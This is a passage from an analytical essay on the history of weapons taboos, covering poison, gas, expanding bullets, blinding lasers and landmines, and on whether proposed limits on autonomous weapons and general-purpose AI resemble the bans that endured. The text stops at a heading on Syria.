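# Why some weapons taboos lasted, and whether limits on dangerous AI share their features

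## What weapons taboos are and how to judge whether they lasted

A weapons taboo is a prohibition that people treat as a moral rule, so a government that breaks it faces shame as well as legal or military consequences. Since the late nineteenth century, states have written such prohibitions into treaties on poison, expanding bullets, chemical weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, with very different results. Historians, lawyers and political scientists have asked why some of these prohibitions held in wartime and others did not, and the question now matters to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI).

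The AI limits discussed here range from a ban on autonomous weapons to restrictions on general-purpose AI models. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human decision, and they resemble weapons that states have banned before. General-purpose models, by contrast, are mostly civilian products that armies can also use. One example of a restriction on them is a cap on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

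States have not simply banned the cruellest weapons. An army may use a laser to guide a bomb that kills a soldier, but it may not use a laser designed to blind that soldier. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) recounts how states opposed to any rule on such lasers argued that blindness was better than death. Doswald-Beck was then deputy head of the legal division at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, which heard this argument so often that it printed a standard reply.

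Police in New York, France and Switzerland use expanding bullets, which flatten and widen inside the body, but the law of war forbids soldiers to use them. The legal article *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017) defends the difference on the grounds that police cartridges often carry less energy than military rifle rounds and so cause less severe wounds, and that police officers shoot under restrictions that do not apply in battle. By contrast, the US Defense Department argued in its 2015 manual on the law of war that states evidently do not regard these bullets as inherently inhumane, since police forces use them so widely.

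### Taboos, treaties and custom

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that never signed anything. One reason the ICRC (1995) gave for compiling such rules is that a treaty may not cover a problem, or a state at war may never have joined the treaty. For example, only 34 states became parties to the 1899 declaration against expanding bullets, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in the ICRC's study of customary law, concluded that the prohibition applies to everyone, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States has objected that the study relies too heavily on military manuals and non-binding UN resolutions and too little on what armies do in operations.

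A taboo is an attitude, and it may not match either kind of law. Many arms treaties limit weapons that are not taboo. For example, a country that exceeded the limits of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty would have broken a promise, but few people would have thought its battleships disgraceful.

Prohibitions also differ in what they forbid. A use ban forbids employing a weapon, and a possession ban also forbids making or keeping it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) adds other kinds of control, from agreements that keep a technology out of new hands to treaties that cap the number of weapons in peacetime. Soldiers break a use ban on the battlefield, where the enemy can see the result, while a state can break a possession ban out of sight in a factory. Possession bans therefore raise the problem of verification, which is how parties check that others keep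 an agreement, by means ranging from satellites to on-site inspection.

That problem shaped the laser ban. Ten states wanted it to cover production, but four objected that there was no time to negotiate the verification this would require. The chairman of the talks also doubted that a production ban could work without intrusive checks. The final text forbids only use and transfer. The Biological Weapons Convention of the early 1970s, by contrast, forbids possession even though it has no inspection system.

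### Unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons

Most weapons bans are based on two legal principles. The older one protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Its classic statement is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. The signatories reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling enemy soldiers is enough to achieve it. They concluded that a weapon exceeds this aim if it uselessly worsens the suffering of disabled men or makes their death inevitable. The ICRC's *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury* treats the principle as customary law in all armed conflicts, and the International Court of Justice has called it one of the cardinal principles of humanitarian law.

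The principle condemns harm as "unnecessary" when it adds nothing to the military result, so it permits terrible wounds that serve a military purpose. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves glass in the body. Surgeons struggle to remove the glass because it does not show on an X-ray, yet the soldier was already out of the fight. Because the legal test considers a weapon's usefulness, we should expect that states could do without many of the weapons they have banned on this ground.

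In practice the principle has rarely settled a case on its own. When the ICRC asked experts in 1991 whether blinding soldiers with lasers was already illegal, they disagreed, though the great majority favoured a specific treaty. Doswald-Beck also found that many officials readily agreed that civilians needed protection but were reluctant to accept that the law limits the damage one may do to enemy soldiers during combat.

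The other principle protects civilians by forbidding indiscriminate weapons and attacks, those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. According to *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, treaty law first codified the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks in 1977, in an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The idea is older, since in 1907 states banned drifting naval mines that stayed live for more than an hour, to protect merchant ships and fishermen. Anti-personnel landmines raise the same problem on land because anyone who steps on one can set it off. Gas violates both principles, and the 1925 protocol against it aimed to protect both soldiers and city-dwellers. Blinding lasers can be aimed precisely and do not kill, so their opponents had to base their case on the suffering the lasers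 cause.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Much of the modern bargaining over these principles takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980 with 128 parties. The convention itself contains general provisions on matters such as entry into force and amendment. The actual restrictions stand in separate protocols, and a state chooses which of them to accept:

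- Protocol I bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays.
- Protocol II restricts mines and booby-traps.
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV bans blinding lasers.
- Protocol V deals with the clearance of unexploded munitions after a war.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lets states add protocols as new weapons appear. States used this process to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, and it is why diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons under the convention.

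The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. At the review conference of November 2026, a majority wanted to begin treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that the conference could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban.

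The legal consultant Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), argues that consensus can turn the CCW into a ceiling on regulation, because the most reluctant states determine how strict the rules are. But a rule adopted by consensus already has the assent of the major military powers taking part. In the 1990s, supporters of a complete landmine ban gave up on consensus and wrote the Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW. The treaty was much stricter, but several of the largest military powers did not join.

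The table sets out the five prohibitions. Its last column lists states that never joined the main treaty, and custom may still bind them.

| Weapon | Main legal texts | What they forbid | Inspection | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Hague Convention of 1899, restated in 1907 | Use in war | None | None; the rule is also custom |
| Expanding bullets | Hague Declaration of 1899 | Use in war | None | United States |
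| Chemical weapons | Hague Declaration of 1899; Geneva Protocol of 1925; Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 | Use; since the 1993 convention also development, production and stockpiling | Yes, under the 1993 convention | No permanent member of the UN Security Council |
| Blinding lasers | CCW Protocol IV of 1995, in force since 1998 | Use and transfer | None | No permanent member of the UN Security Council |
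| Anti-personnel landmines | CCW Protocol II of 1980, amended in 1996; Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, in force since 1999 | Protocol II restricts use; the Mine Ban Treaty forbids use, production, stockpiling and transfer | No routine inspection; parties report on themselves | United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan (Mine Ban Treaty) |

### Four measures of durability

Durability means how well a prohibition lasts, and no single number can measure it. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful only when it restrains what states do, and they treat success as a matter of degree because almost every agreement has had some violators. Using four measures together gives a fairer assessment.

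Membership is the easiest measure to count. By October 2015 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 192 parties, and a UN record of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109. But totals don't show which states belong. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the danger from Russia, while Lebanon joined, so the total fell only from 166 to 162 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026; ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). All five departing states lie on or near the Russian border, where a ban on mines is hardest to keep.

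Restraint in war means that armies that had the weapon, and some reason to use it, held back. A country at peace that has never owned nerve gas provides no evidence either way. A country's treaty membership also doesn't always match its conduct. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet according to Abramson it used antipersonnel mines only once in the decades that followed, in Afghanistan in 2002. Ukraine is a party to the treaty, but monitors have found that it uses them.

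The response to violations includes how the accused behaves as well as how everyone else does. An accused government may defend the act openly, or it may deny it, which suggests that it still regards the act as shameful. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign against mines, records that Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border in 2025 and that Cambodia denied it. Ukraine, by contrast, announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. The other parties answered that the treaty does not allow suspension. They expressed "regret" about the five withdrawals, and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that the text was too weak. Objections like these show that a norm still has defenders, but states risk little by making them, so sanctions or lost alliances would be stronger evidence.

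The last measure, recovery or spread, is whether other states return to the rule after a breach, and perhaps even strengthen it, or follow the violator. This takes years to become clear. A ban that nobody has broken can't yet be judged on this measure or on the response to violations. Such a ban may be very strong, or nobody may yet have wanted the weapon badly enough to break it.

### Seven features that may explain the difference

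Seven features recur in explanations of why some prohibitions outlast others. Each has a plausible logic.

- Military marginality is the condition of a weapon that adds little to what armies can already do by other means, and it may matter because giving up such a weapon costs almost nothing.
- Stigma is the disgrace that attaches to a weapon and its users, whatever the weapon's usefulness, and it may hold back a government that has a sound military reason to break the rule.
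- Verifiability may matter because a state that cannot check on its rivals has a motive to cheat before they do.
- Great-power support, the acceptance of a ban by the states most able to make or use the weapon, may matter because without it the largest arsenals stay in place and frightened neighbours have a reason to leave.
- A bright line is a rule simple enough that all sides can tell when someone has crossed it, which may prevent a slide from small exceptions to general use.
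- Reciprocity, restraint that each side keeps because it expects the other to answer in kind, may work even between enemies who care nothing for law or reputation.
- Early timing may help because a pre-emptive ban, one that states agree before armies have widely used the weapon, faces fewer stockpiles, trained units and manufacturers with an interest in keeping it.

These explanations are hard to separate. Great powers may support a ban because they see little use for the weapon, in which case their support partly reflects its low military value. Stigma may lead armies to avoid a weapon, but a weapon may also come to seem strange and disgraceful after long disuse. When states ban a weapon early, nobody yet knows how useful it would have been. With seven features and only five prohibitions, the case histories cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, but they can show which explanations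 fit the events.

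## Poison and gas up to the Geneva Protocol of 1925

The rule against poison is much older than the treaties that now contain it. The Hindu Laws of Manu told warriors not to fight with weapons that were concealed, barbed or smeared with poison. EU Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* calls this the earliest recorded ban, more than 2,000 years old, and describes similar Islamic and Christian codes that came later. These codes applied only within the community that wrote them and did not protect enemies of another faith.

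European jurists turned the objection to poison into a general rule. *The Poison Weapons Taboo* (Cole, 1998) lists Gentili and Grotius in the seventeenth century, Vattel in the eighteenth and Lieber in the nineteenth among those who condemned poison as contrary to the laws of war or of nature. The Brussels Declaration of 1874 forbade "poison or poisoned weapons" but was never ratified. The Hague Regulations of 1899 made the ban binding. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) reports that the delegates adopted it without controversy or even substantive discussion.

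### Why people condemned poison so early

One explanation for the taboo on poison is revulsion at secret killing. The twelfth-century monk William of Malmesbury wrote that a man who shoots poisoned arrows kills with "venom, and not valour". In *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, Moon (2008) finds the same idea in military manuals, where the ban on poison is part of what separates a soldier from a criminal. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum suggested that humans have an inborn aversion to toxic substances. But such an aversion can't fully explain the taboo, since Cole reports that the Yanomami of South America routinely fought with poisoned arrows.

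Another explanation for the taboo on poison is that strong rulers wanted to outlaw a weapon of the weak. Guards and castle walls could protect a king from swords but not from poison in his food. A 1968 study for the US arms control agency held that the ban on poison entered international law mainly because rivals so often poisoned medieval monarchs. The political scientist Richard Price takes a similar view. This explains the hostility of courts and jurists well, but it does less to explain why the !Kung of southwest Africa, who had no kings to protect, hunted with poisoned arrows but did not use them in war.

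The last explanation is that poison was of little use in open battle. In 1928 the legal writer M. W. Royse proposed that, roughly, the more effective a weapon is, the less the law restricts it. Vattel had argued in 1758 that poison made war deadlier without giving either side an advantage. This is also an argument from reciprocity, because it assumes that both sides would use poison. The !Kung case fits this explanation poorly too, since they knew their arrows worked. But by 1899 armies with rifles and artillery had little need of poisoned blades, which may be why nobody at The Hague objected to the rule. The explanations are compatible, and too little evidence survives to rank them.

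### The gas declaration of 1899

The same conference adopted a separate, narrow declaration on gas. In the ICRC's text of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agree not to use projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases. This covered shells but no other way of releasing gas, and arguably not shells that also scattered shrapnel. States could still make and store gas shells. The ban applied only in wars between parties and lapsed once a non-party joined the fighting.

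Only the United States voted against the ban on gas shells at the 1899 Hague conference, while Britain made its own vote conditional on unanimity. Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, records why the American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, opposed it. Mahan argued that no such shell was yet in practical use, so nobody could know whether it would be decisive or would cause more injury than war required. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, yet navies now used both without scruple. He also thought it illogical to be tender about choking men with gas when a navy was allowed to sink an ironclad at midnight and leave four or five hundred men to be "choked by water". His first objection was fair by the standard of unnecessary suffering, because in 1899 nobody could measure either the injuries or the military result.

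*Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) argues that most delegates accepted the declaration largely because they attached little significance to it. Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo* points out that they were renouncing a weapon nobody had developed.

Novelty alone did not make a weapon easy to ban. No army had yet adopted automatic rifles, but Holls records that when the conference voted on them, Russia was the only great power willing to forgo them. The conference also shelved a Russian proposal to prohibit new weapons based on chemistry or electricity. The most likely reason it banned gas but not automatic rifles is that every general could see what a faster rifle would do, while few expected much from gas.

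The American refusal already carried some stigma, even though the weapon did not yet exist. Price quotes a member of the US delegation who noticed "a certain disposition" among others "to attach odium" to the US position.

### How the declaration failed in 1915

By early 1915 the armies on the western front had dug in, and neither side could break through. Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the German General Staff, later wrote that ordinary weapons often failed completely against trenches. He saw gas as the answer, partly because German industry could supply it without too much strain.

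On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry more than 160 tons of chlorine into French lines. The soldiers there, many of them Moroccan and Algerian, had no protection, and the survivors fled. Estimates of the dead vary about sevenfold. *Second Battle of Ypres*, an encyclopedia article, gives 800 to 1,400 deaths among 2,000 to 3,000 casualties, and Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* gives over 1,000 deaths. World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* gives 5,000 to 6,000 deaths and another 10,000 injured.

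Germany argued that it had not broken the declaration, because the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles. This was correct on the declaration's wording. However, Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, points out that all the major powers had also ratified the Hague rules against poison and unnecessary suffering, which don't depend on how a weapon delivers its harm. Germany's defenders also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

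The German officer Rudolf Binding wrote about gas in his diary, correctly predicting that the world would "rage about it at first and then imitate us". The British general Charles Ferguson called gas a cowardly form of warfare, but reasoned that the Allies must not refuse to copy the enemy's weapons if they could win no other way.

The wording of the 1899 declaration may have slowed the escalation a little. Price notes that the French and British at first forbade their own troops to fire shells filled with phosgene or prussic acid, both far deadlier than tear gas. France allowed phosgene shells only in February 1916, when its position at Verdun looked critical. In 1919 the head of the French chemical service claimed that France had waited until Germany violated the declaration's wording by firing gas shells of comparable toxicity. Price advises caution about such post-war accounts, because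 the official had an obvious interest in blaming Germany.

After that, little restraint remained on the battlefield. Mustard gas followed phosgene, and by 1918 high commands had left the decision to fire gas shells to local commanders, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Soldiers at the front had come to see gas as one more nuisance, like rats and rain. The Independent reports that by the end of the war the Allies had used more gas than Germany. The declaration had already stopped applying, under its own terms, because the United States entered the war in 1917 without having joined it.

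Cole notes that the armies remained reluctant to use gas against civilians, even as inhibitions about bombing cities with explosives weakened. Price attributes this reluctance to fear of retaliation as much as to conscience.

Mattox puts total gas casualties at about 1.29 million, of whom roughly 93 per cent survived. That implies some 90,000 deaths, close to The Independent's figure of nearly 100,000. The official British count was 180,983 gassed, of whom 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. Supporters of gas used such figures to present it as a humane weapon, since bullets and shrapnel killed a far larger share of those they hit. But The Trench reports that declassified documents later showed that the British statistics left out whole categories of victims, and nobody had yet counted long-term harm.

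### From Washington to Geneva

The peace treaty of 1919 forbade Germany from making or possessing chemical weapons, but the victors were slow to accept limits on themselves. In 1920 a commission of officers advising the League of Nations concluded that gas was cruel but no more so than other weapons, provided armies used it only against soldiers. Experts at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 agreed that states could ban the use of gas against cities but not against enemy forces.

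The American delegation overruled them. Its advisory committee wanted gas classed with poisoning wells and spreading disease, and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes secured a complete ban on its use. The treaty never took effect, because France objected to its separate rules on submarines.

The United States tried again at a Geneva conference on the arms trade in 1925, this time by proposing to ban exports of poison gas. Zanders (2026) reports in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that countries without a chemical industry complained that the ban would leave them helpless against countries that had one. The delegates also had no good way to tell war gases from industrial chemicals. So they took the Washington wording, added a ban on bacteriological warfare at Poland's insistence, and signed it as a separate protocol on 17 June.

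The Geneva Protocol closed two loopholes in the 1899 wording. It forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so it covers gas released from cylinders and gas shells that also serve another purpose. But it bans only the use of these weapons, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Geneva Protocol* notes that the treaty has no verification mechanism.

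The parties also accepted the ban only "as between themselves". Zanders explains that this left colonial peoples and rebels unprotected, and that a state attacked with gas could reply in kind. Many governments made the right to reply explicit in reservations. France declared in 1926 that the ban would not bind it toward an enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules, and FAS's *Geneva Protocol* records similar conditions from Britain and the Soviet Union. In effect, these states promised not to use gas first. NTI's page, archived in April 2026, still lists 23 countries with reservations, including the United States, China and India.

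These terms left states to enforce the Protocol by threatening to retaliate in kind. A government and its enemies could all keep stockpiles, train troops and make such threats without breaking the Protocol.

### Price's genealogy and the older rule on poison

Price asks why gas became forbidden when so many other terrible weapons became ordinary. His method, genealogy, comes from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how people came to draw a moral line where they did, through accidents, struggles for power and changes in how they spoke about the thing condemned, without assuming that some quality of that thing explains the rule.

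In Price's account, the taboo on gas owes much to luck. Delegates in 1899 banned gas shells because the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies seeking tariffs and military gas departments trying to avoid closure exaggerated what gas could do. In March 1921 the *New York Times*, drawing on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, ran a headline about a poison that would kill anyone touched by three drops. The campaign frightened the public into demanding a ban. By 1926 the lobbyists were downplaying the danger, and the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming opposition to gas on hysteria and propaganda.

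Price and Tannenwald argue that the Washington delegates accepted a ban because they thought it only repeated earlier ones, and the Geneva Protocol then copied the Washington ban. They think agreement between the wars would have been unlikely without the 1899 declaration. American officials pressed for the prohibition while recognising that their country would give up "a material advantage", so Price also rejects the idea that states ban only useless weapons.

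A simpler explanation is that the ancient rule against poison was extended to gas because gas is a poison. Moon holds that the norm against chemical weapons builds on the older taboo, and good evidence links the two. During the Crimean War of the 1850s, well before any treaty on gas, Britain rejected a plan to smother the enemy with choking smoke on the grounds that no honourable combatant could use it. The American advisers' comparison of gas with poisoned wells came from the same tradition.

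But the older taboo on poison does not fully explain the taboo on gas. If everyone had understood gas to be poison, the 1899 conference would hardly have needed a separate declaration. The general rule on poison did not stop any major army from using gas after 1915. Zanders shows that the legal committee of the 1925 conference could not agree that international law already prohibited gas, and Italy's delegate said flatly that it did not.

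Price's account has a gap too. Between the wars people feared bombers as well as gas, yet the Washington conference declined to ban bombers. This may be partly because no equally well-established prohibition covered them, but governments had also invested heavily in air forces and expected much from them, whereas gas had won no decisive victory and masks had reduced its effect. On balance, the old rule made it natural to call gas disgraceful, the declaration gave diplomats a text to reaffirm, and the moderate military value of gas made their success possible.

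### Durability up to 1925

Most major powers joined the 1899 gas declaration and, within a few years, the Protocol. The one large exception was the United States, which never accepted the declaration and did not become a party to the Protocol until 1975, although it had proposed the Protocol's central rule.

The 1899 declaration failed to restrain the use of gas in war. Armies did spare civilians, but at least partly because they feared retaliation. They also delayed using the deadliest shells, but for less than a year after Ypres. The ban on traditional forms of poison held better, though armies had little reason to break it.

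Germany openly defended the attack as humane, which suggests that the stigma was weak, but it also took care to argue that releasing gas from cylinders was legal. The Allies protested the violation and then used gas themselves.

The prohibition did best on recovery after being broken. In 1925, ten years after Ypres, states that had used gas against one another signed a broader ban than the one they had violated. The new ban was still only a promise, and the same governments reserved the right to retaliate.

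## Chemical weapons since 1925

The Second World War was the hardest test of the Geneva Protocol. The main powers entered the war with stocks of gas, and most of them had used gas against one another in the First World War. Japan used gas in China, but otherwise the main powers did not gas one another's armies except in a few isolated incidents, even though they broke nearly every other limit on how they fought.

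Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, notes that governments between the wars had condemned three methods of warfare as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. In 1939 they hoped to keep all three limits. The limit on submarine attacks collapsed soon after the fighting began and the limit on bombing in 1940, but the limit on gas lasted the whole war. A good explanation of the restraint on gas should therefore also explain why threats and promises did not restrain submarine attacks and bombing.

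### Fear of retaliation

The simplest explanation is that each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. At the start of the war, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey, reports that enemy use was always going to be the trigger for Allied use, and that the Axis governments knew the Allies had gas. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces.

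But both sides could also retaliate against bombing, and they bombed each other anyway. Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of gas in return should have restrained governments more than fear of incendiary raids. Gas was also more effective when used by surprise. Hermann Ochsner, the general in charge of German chemical warfare, thought the attacker had the advantage because he chose the time and place, while the defender had to keep his troops constantly ready. Mutual fear might therefore have tempted each side to strike first.

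Retaliation also depends on knowing who broke the rule. Early in 1942 Stalin feared a German gas attack, and Churchill promised that Britain would respond to one by using gas against Germany. Legro reports that this promise alarmed the British chiefs of staff, partly because they had no way to check any Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

### Armies that did not want gas

Legro's own explanation is military culture, an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. Many British army officers disliked gas after the First World War because it had complicated the battlefield and brought civilian chemists into their affairs. The air force saw some use for gas but would not give up high-explosive and incendiary bombs to make room for it. German doctrine relied on fast movement and on local commanders making their own decisions. Gas would have clogged supply lines, required central control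 and produced casualties who needed intensive care.

His best evidence is how these organisations reacted to accidents. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command assumed the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German headquarters received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard wounds, but headquarters decided it lacked objective evidence and took no action.

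The Allies behaved similarly in December 1943, when German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian harbour of Bari. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports and, when they could no longer hide the accident, prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first.

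In August 1940, by contrast, twelve German bombers hit London by mistake, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Legro attributes the difference to the Royal Air Force, which had built its plans, training and equipment around bombing the enemy's homeland.

Legro compares seven cases of submarine, air and chemical warfare and finds that military culture predicts all their outcomes. The more common theory, that all armies push for escalation once a war has begun, predicts three. However, Legro worked out each service's culture knowing how the cases ended, so this is a weaker test than a forecast. He also leaves open where the dislike of gas came from.

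### Little value against mobile, protected armies

Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), argues that modern armies gave up gas because high explosives work better. He borrows the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of fighting, in which troops survive by hiding and win by moving quickly around the enemy. Such an army gains little from gas, which contaminates the ground its troops want to cross.

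Defence against gas is also cheap. Devereaux estimates that a modern mask costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, which together is less than the price of a soldier's rifle, whereas no wearable armour stops a one-ton bomb. Small amounts of gas kill relatively few people, even when the victims are unprotected and in a confined space. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring about 1,000. An army would need tons of sarin to cause mass casualties in the open.

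On this view, gas remains useful for terrorising civilians and for wars between poorly trained armies that fight from fixed positions. Devereaux doubts that morality or fear of escalation would have stopped Stalin from using a war-winning weapon when German troops were outside Moscow. He notes that the United States and Russia refuse to give up landmines but agreed to destroy their chemical weapons.

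But commanders at the time rated gas more highly than Devereaux does. Legro finds that every participant in the war thought it had significant military value. After trials in December 1939, British officers called it "a potential weapon of great value", and in July 1944 British planners thought gas might help if the advance stalled in Italy or France. The commanders may have been wrong, but they would have acted on what they believed.

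### Stigma

Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation mattered, but argue that it mattered so much only because decades of law and condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons. In their account, armies were poorly prepared to use gas in 1939 because opposition to it had kept them from adopting it as a standard weapon. That opposition also made the first use of gas a dramatic political step, unlike the first use of a bigger bomb.

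The best evidence that stigma restrained the use of gas comes from the American war in the Pacific. Japanese soldiers held caves and tunnels where gas would have been very effective, and Price and Tannenwald judge that Japan could not have retaliated in kind. American troops burned those soldiers alive with flamethrowers, yet Legro notes that some people considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Price and Tannenwald cite other wars in which the stronger side did not use chemical weapons even though it faced no threat of chemical retaliation, including the Korean War and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria.

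They may understate the danger of retaliation in the Pacific. Japan could still have gassed Chinese troops on a larger scale, and until Germany surrendered, a gas war in Asia might have spread to Europe. But by the summer of 1945 these risks were much smaller, and the United States still did not use gas.

### Ethiopia, China, the death camps and the Allied plans

Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, so the attack fits the retaliation explanation. It fits Devereaux's less well, because Italy already had far better conventional weapons. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo then applied mainly between "civilised" states, and they quote Italy's claim that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". This makes stigma hard to separate from retaliation, since most of the peoples Europeans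 called uncivilised had no gas. It also doesn't explain why the United States didn't use gas against Japan, because contempt for the Japanese was widespread in wartime America.

Japan's conduct also suggests that deterrence worked. Japan used gas against China, which could hardly retaliate, but not on any scale against the Americans or the British. Britain chose not to make an issue of Japan's use of gas. In 1942 the army feared that retaliation would bring gas attacks on India, and in 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas.

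Nazi Germany murdered Jews and others with gas in extermination camps but refrained from using it on the battlefield. Its leaders had no moral objection to killing people with gas. If stigma restrained them at all, it did so indirectly, through an army that had never fully adopted gas or through the expected reaction of other states. Fear of retaliation and low military value explain the contrast more easily, because the prisoners, unlike enemy soldiers, had neither weapons nor masks.

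The Allied plans show how conditional the restraint was. In July 1944 Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to study using gas against Germany. They advised against it, and Legro reports that the air force in particular did not want to cut its loads of explosives and incendiaries. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* quotes the historian Ulf Schmidt, who thinks scholars have not acknowledged "how very close" the Allies came to a full-scale chemical attack.

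Fear of retaliation best explains who suffered gas attacks, since the victims in Ethiopia and China could not respond in kind. That fear deterred gas attacks as well as it did because most generals saw little to gain from gas and so did not want to use an accident as a pretext for starting them. Stigma best explains American restraint in the Pacific, and it probably contributed to the armies' lack of preparation for gas warfare.

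### The Iran-Iraq War

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and turned to gas after its mobile offensive failed. According to Devereaux, it first used gas to stop massed Iranian infantry and later to open the way for its own attacks. Many of the Iranians were badly equipped, and some units were short of rifles, so the case fits his argument that gas is a weapon for weak armies fighting other weak armies. Iraq's weapons included mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and tabun, according to The Conversation. In March 1988 Iraq gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians.

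Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. Its leaders then said they supported the general prohibition but had a right to defend their territory. Price and Tannenwald contrast this with 1915, when Germany argued that gas was no crueller than artillery. By the 1980s, even a government that relied on gas did not defend it as humane. But the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told a European audience that they were "living on a civilized continent", implying that the rule suited their circumstances better than Iraq's.

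Other governments did little about Iraq's chemical attacks. Price calls their reaction tepid and sees it as part of an older pattern of industrial states quietly tolerating the use of gas outside their own part of the world. Iraq therefore got the military benefit and faced almost no penalty, which was a worse failure of the Protocol than the attacks alone.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Price and The Conversation both attribute the treaty that followed to the shock of Iraq's attacks. The great powers also had less reason to resist a treaty. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Devereaux argues that both countries had spent the Cold War looking for an effective way to use gas against each other and had not found one.

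The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, it bans possession as well as use, and it does not allow retaliation in kind. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, to verify compliance.

Verification begins with each member declaring its chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals above set quantities. OPCW inspectors then watch the weapons being destroyed and make routine visits to the civilian plants to check that they match the declarations.

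Routine inspections can't find a site that a government has hidden, so the treaty also provides for challenge inspections. Any member may ask for an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. If inspectors found nothing, the government that asked would embarrass itself and might provoke a request in return.

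Companies and armed forces worried that inspectors would learn their secrets. The treaty therefore lets a state under challenge inspection cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means. The OPCW also restricts what its staff may do with the information they collect. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) calls this policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

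The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) announced that members had finished destroying all declared stockpiles that July. These held about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, most of it Russian and American. The treaty's last extended deadline was 2012, but Russia did not finish until 2017 and the United States until 2023. Even so, the largest possessors gave up weapons they had kept for decades and let foreign inspectors watch.

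### Syria from 2013

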